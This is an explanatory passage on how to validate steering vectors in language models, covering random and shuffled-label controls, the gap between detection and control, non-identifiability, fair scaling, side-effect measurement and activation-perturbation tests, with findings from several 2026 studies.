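Steering with random directions shows how much any push of that size would do, since even a random push can have some effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. On questions where the model had given an unstable wrong answer, steering raised the rate at which it declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions chosen to disturb neutral text just as much raised the rate by 7, 9 and 1 points.

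Directions from shuffled labels are a harder comparison because they come from the same texts and contain the same kinds of variation. For loose sets, the researcher randomly reassigns the happy and sad labels. For minimal pairs, shuffling partners would leave the vector unchanged, so the researcher instead reverses the sign of some differences.

The shuffle should reverse exactly half of the signs. With completely random signs, a small set of pairs will usually keep some of the shift from sad to happy, and rescaling the vector to a standard length can make that remainder large. If all pairs agreed perfectly, every vector shuffled this way would point along the real one or directly away from it. With 12 pairs, there are 924 ways to reverse six, which is enough for a comparison.

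If a direction beats these controls, the consistent difference between the two sets affects the output. That difference may still include a confound, because reversing half the signs cancels the confound along with the mood. Testing with arbitrary continuations, as CausalGym's selectivity score does, can help detect directions that change the output regardless of the concept.

### Detection and control can come apart

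A vector that detects happiness well may steer badly, and the reverse is also possible. Sadeghi and Becker studied this with a family of directions that runs from something like a probe to the difference in means $v$:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v.$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the two sets, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives less weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, and a very large $\lambda$ leaves the direction of $v$ almost unchanged. If $v = (1, 1)$ and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 9, $\lambda = 0$ gives a direction along $(1, 0.11)$ and $\lambda = 5$ gives one along $(1, 0.43)$.

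The experiments covered truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews. The best detectors in each of the three models ranked a positive example above a negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference in means. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the layer was also varied.

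How well the best detector worked for steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them worked 27 to 56% better than the difference in means. But this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering. A mismatch between extraction texts and test prompts can therefore be mistaken for a property of the directions.

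The difference in means can even steer a model the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in means separated the two sets of questions perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers instead of refusing. A direction built from the model's output weights to favour refusal words was nearly perpendicular to the difference in means (cosine −0.06).

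The mismatch between concepts may explain part of this result, because recognising an invented place isn't the same as refusing to answer. For output format, the researchers did find one direction that detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code markers. Using it removed the markers from every reply, while none of 100 random directions or 10 directions from irrelevant word pairs had any effect.

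*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) also reports that the directions for detecting and steering values in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are nearly perpendicular. Their average absolute cosines were 0.025 to 0.037, compared with about 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. These low cosines are weak evidence that detection and control conflict, because two of Galeone and colleagues' detectors were nearly perfect and had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

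Steering experiments give more direct evidence. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) extracted difference-in-means vectors from individual attention heads in three models. For each of five concepts in each model, they found three vectors that detected the concept well but suppressed it when added to the model's activations. One vector for wealth seeking ranked positive examples above negative ones 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

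The researchers searched for these cases, so the 45 examples don't show how common reversal is. But they developed a score to predict it, based on whether steering one head makes later heads respond as if the concept were present or absent. The score correctly classified 82% of a balanced set of normal and reversed vectors. Using the score to reverse the sign of some vectors improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments with written replies, so reversal was common enough to affect a standard method. A researcher should therefore try both positive and negative strengths before deciding which sign of a vector corresponds to happiness.

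### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a vector detects happiness, makes replies happier and beats every control, it may not be the model's own representation of happiness, because other vectors could produce the same replies. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for this and test it in two models.

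Their argument treats the effect of a small steering vector as linear. Let $o(x)$ be the model's scores for possible next tokens on prompt $x$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix that converts small changes in an activation into changes in those scores. Steering with strength $\alpha$ then gives approximately

$$o(x) + \alpha J(x)v.$$

If a vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)v_0 = 0$, adding any multiple of it to $v$ leaves the output unchanged. For example, if later layers use only the first of two coordinates, steering with $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ has the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.20. The second vector would be much worse for detection, because the projection onto it mostly depends on a coordinate that later layers don't use.

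Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model's computation is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to produce different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output. The proof also requires a nonzero $v_0$ that doesn't affect later layers. For two vectors to be equivalent on every prompt, this must hold for the same $v_0$ on every prompt, which the three assumptions don't guarantee.

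The researchers looked for ignored directions by measuring how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that activations varied substantially along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so most of the space would show no variation whatever the model did. Later layers could also respond strongly to a direction along which activations rarely vary. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether these directions match the ones their proof requires.

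The steering experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, with 50 contrasting pairs for each. The researchers added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the replies. The scores changed by an average of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, below the researchers' threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The added vectors had length 1, so this test is demanding only if the original steering vectors weren't much longer than that.

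Other results from the same paper weaken the claim that the outputs were indistinguishable:

- When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores 54 to 105% as much as steering itself had. The classifiers may have missed real changes.
- In a test on several kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but more noise would normally make a difference measured in standard deviations smaller.
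- For sentiment in Llama, the difference in means and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects. Two vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect.

These problems concern how many equivalent vectors exist and how closely their effects match, but similar replies still can't show which of several vectors the model uses to represent happiness. Although the prompts determine the difference in means exactly, that difference can include components that don't affect the replies.

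### Comparing vectors on the same scale

Steering strength can affect which vector appears better. In the earlier comparison with 100 pairs, the vector from unbiased minimal pairs and the one from loose sets with a 70/30 topic split both contain a mood effect of length 1. At the same multiplier, they push equally hard towards happiness, but the loose vector adds a push of length 1.07 in other directions. If the researcher first rescales both vectors to length 1, the minimal-pair vector pushes 0.98 towards happiness and the loose one 0.68.

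A third option is to choose the strengths so that both vectors disturb unrelated text equally. Sadeghi and Becker did this by measuring

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_v(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

on a set $N$ of neutral sentences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the next-token probabilities with steering, $p_v$, differ from those without it, $p_0$, and is zero if they are the same. This comparison is the fairest of the three for steering, because a vector can't win just by disrupting the model more. But equal disturbance on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disturbance elsewhere.

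Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that measurement choices can make larger models appear easier to steer. This pattern appeared when they used unscaled vectors, kept the layer and strength fixed, and measured the probability of the target word. They audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, but studied the effect of size mainly in five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion.

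The same multiplier gave a different relative strength in each model, because the vector's length ranged from 12 to 27% of the activation's length. Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, compared the target word with a control word, and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. Steering still worked at every size, but there was no longer a significant trend with model size. Any one of the three changes was enough to remove the trend, though the data don't rule out a moderate increase with size.

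Using one fixed layer and strength also made the results erratic. On a pass/fail test of whether steering was specific to the concept, the five models, in order of size, had success rates of 50, 88, 25, 50 and 25%. When the researchers chose the settings on separate concepts, the rates were 71, 100, 79, 79 and 75%. Comparing minimal pairs with loose prompts at one fixed layer could give equally erratic results, so each vector should have its own settings, chosen on validation data with equal effort.

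Poorly matched test concepts can also hide a real relationship. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether steering works better for concepts whose answers can be read from intermediate layers by applying the model's normal output step early. The rank correlation between how readable the answers were and how well steering worked was 0.18 for a mixed collection of tasks, but 0.86 to 0.91 across five models for 24 concepts with two balanced answer groups and consistent templates.

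### Extracting with one design and testing on the other

To test whether a vector depends on its design, the researcher extracts one vector from the adjective pairs and another from the emotion stories, then tests each on held-out examples of both kinds. These numbers are invented, and give the probability that a happy text scores above a sad one:

| Vector from | Tested on pairs | Tested on stories |
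|---|---|---|
| Adjective pairs | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Emotion stories | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the pair vector keeps (0.80 − 0.5)/(0.97 − 0.5), or 64%, of the story vector's above-chance performance on stories. The story vector keeps 44% of the pair vector's above-chance performance on pairs. Sadeghi and Becker use this kind of ratio to measure how well a probe transfers between models.

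Good transfer in both directions would rule out the most obvious design-specific biases, such as mentions of sweaty palms in the stories. The vectors could still share a confound, for example if the happy texts were more intense than the sad ones in both designs.

Poor transfer is harder to interpret. One vector may come from a single token and the other from an average over many, so they might fail on each other's texts even if both represent mood. The researcher should repeat the test with both vectors taken from the same layer and, where possible, the same kind of token. Examples from a third source, such as the crossed formats used to study evaluation awareness, would help show which vector depends on its own format.

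A full comparison should also include steering with both vectors on the same ordinary questions, at strengths that disturb neutral text equally. The pair vector could detect named moods better while the story vector has more effect on replies.

### Measuring unintended changes

KL on neutral text measures how much steering disturbs the model, but not which behaviours change. A vector that does nothing scores a perfect zero, so KL is only useful alongside a measure of the intended effect. Billa combines the two by dividing the increase in the target answer's probability by the KL on 50 unrelated prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, on tasks such as continuing the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at the method's recommended layer and zero at the middle layer, where steering had no effect.

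To find out what else changes, Ong and colleagues had a language model score every steered reply on all 67 of their behaviours. For each steered behaviour, they used up to 96 prompts, five strengths and four replies per strength. They then calculated how fast each score rose or fell with steering strength. The prompts included coding questions, emotional messages and borderline-harmful requests, because a change in refusal, for example, can appear only when there is something to refuse.

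The researchers wrote most of these prompts, so their wording could have created apparent links between behaviours. To limit this, they tested each prompt set beforehand and kept it only if steering changed the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other. They also ran three controls:

1. The tiny effect of random directions, mentioned in the first section, held even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control was small, with six measurements and one random seed.
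2. Similarity between the scoring instructions for different behaviours explained only a few percent of the side effects.
3. Similarity between behaviours' scores on ordinary, unsteered replies didn't predict the side effects on behaviours left out of the analysis.

These controls make it unlikely that the test prompts or scoring instructions produced the side effects. They don't test the roughly 50 pairs of prompts used to extract each direction, which could also contain confounds. A single pattern, ranging from brief to elaborate replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. This pattern could reflect a real link between behaviours, or it could have arisen because the positive prompts asked for more elaborate replies. Extracting the directions again from prompts by another writer, matched for how much detail they request, would help show which explanation is right.

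The scores are also uncertain. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of scores agreed closely enough to meet the planned standard for only four. A happy/sad study could measure fewer behaviours and use more human ratings. Length, warmth, agreement with the user and factual accuracy would be good choices, since any of them might change when replies are happier.

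### Perturbing activations

The last test measures the response inside the model, so it doesn't require scoring any text. The researcher rotates an activation slightly towards the vector at an early layer and measures how far the activations near the end of the model move. Let $\hat a$ be the activation scaled to length 1, and $\hat v$ the part of the vector perpendicular to it, also scaled to length 1. Rotating by an angle $\theta$ gives

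$$a' = \lVert a \rVert\left(\cos\theta\;\hat a + \sin\theta\;\hat v\right).$$

Rotating the activation by an angle $\theta$ keeps its length the same, so a larger activation can't explain the model's response. The researcher increases $\theta$ in small steps and repeats the procedure with random directions.

Models often respond little to small random perturbations, possibly because they suppress interference between the many concepts they represent. If so, a direction that represents a concept should produce a strong response at a smaller angle than a random direction does. Difference-in-means directions between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female texts show this pattern. The response to a mood vector could be weaker, because happy and sad sentences may differ less than texts in two languages.

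The random directions should be differences between the activations of unrelated texts. These differences follow the directions in which activations normally vary, so they give a stronger comparison than completely random vectors. All perturbations also need to start at the same layer, because their effects vary by layer. Billa found that steering Gemma 2 2B worked worse at layers where random perturbations had larger effects, with rank correlations of −0.73 to −0.99 for five kinds of task.

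An early response shows that the model is unusually sensitive to the direction, but a confound can also produce one. For example, a vector that mostly represents sentence length could pass the test if later layers use length. The researcher can check by removing the suspected confound's direction from the vector and repeating the test. If the early response disappears, the confound probably caused it, unless the confound's direction overlaps with the mood direction.
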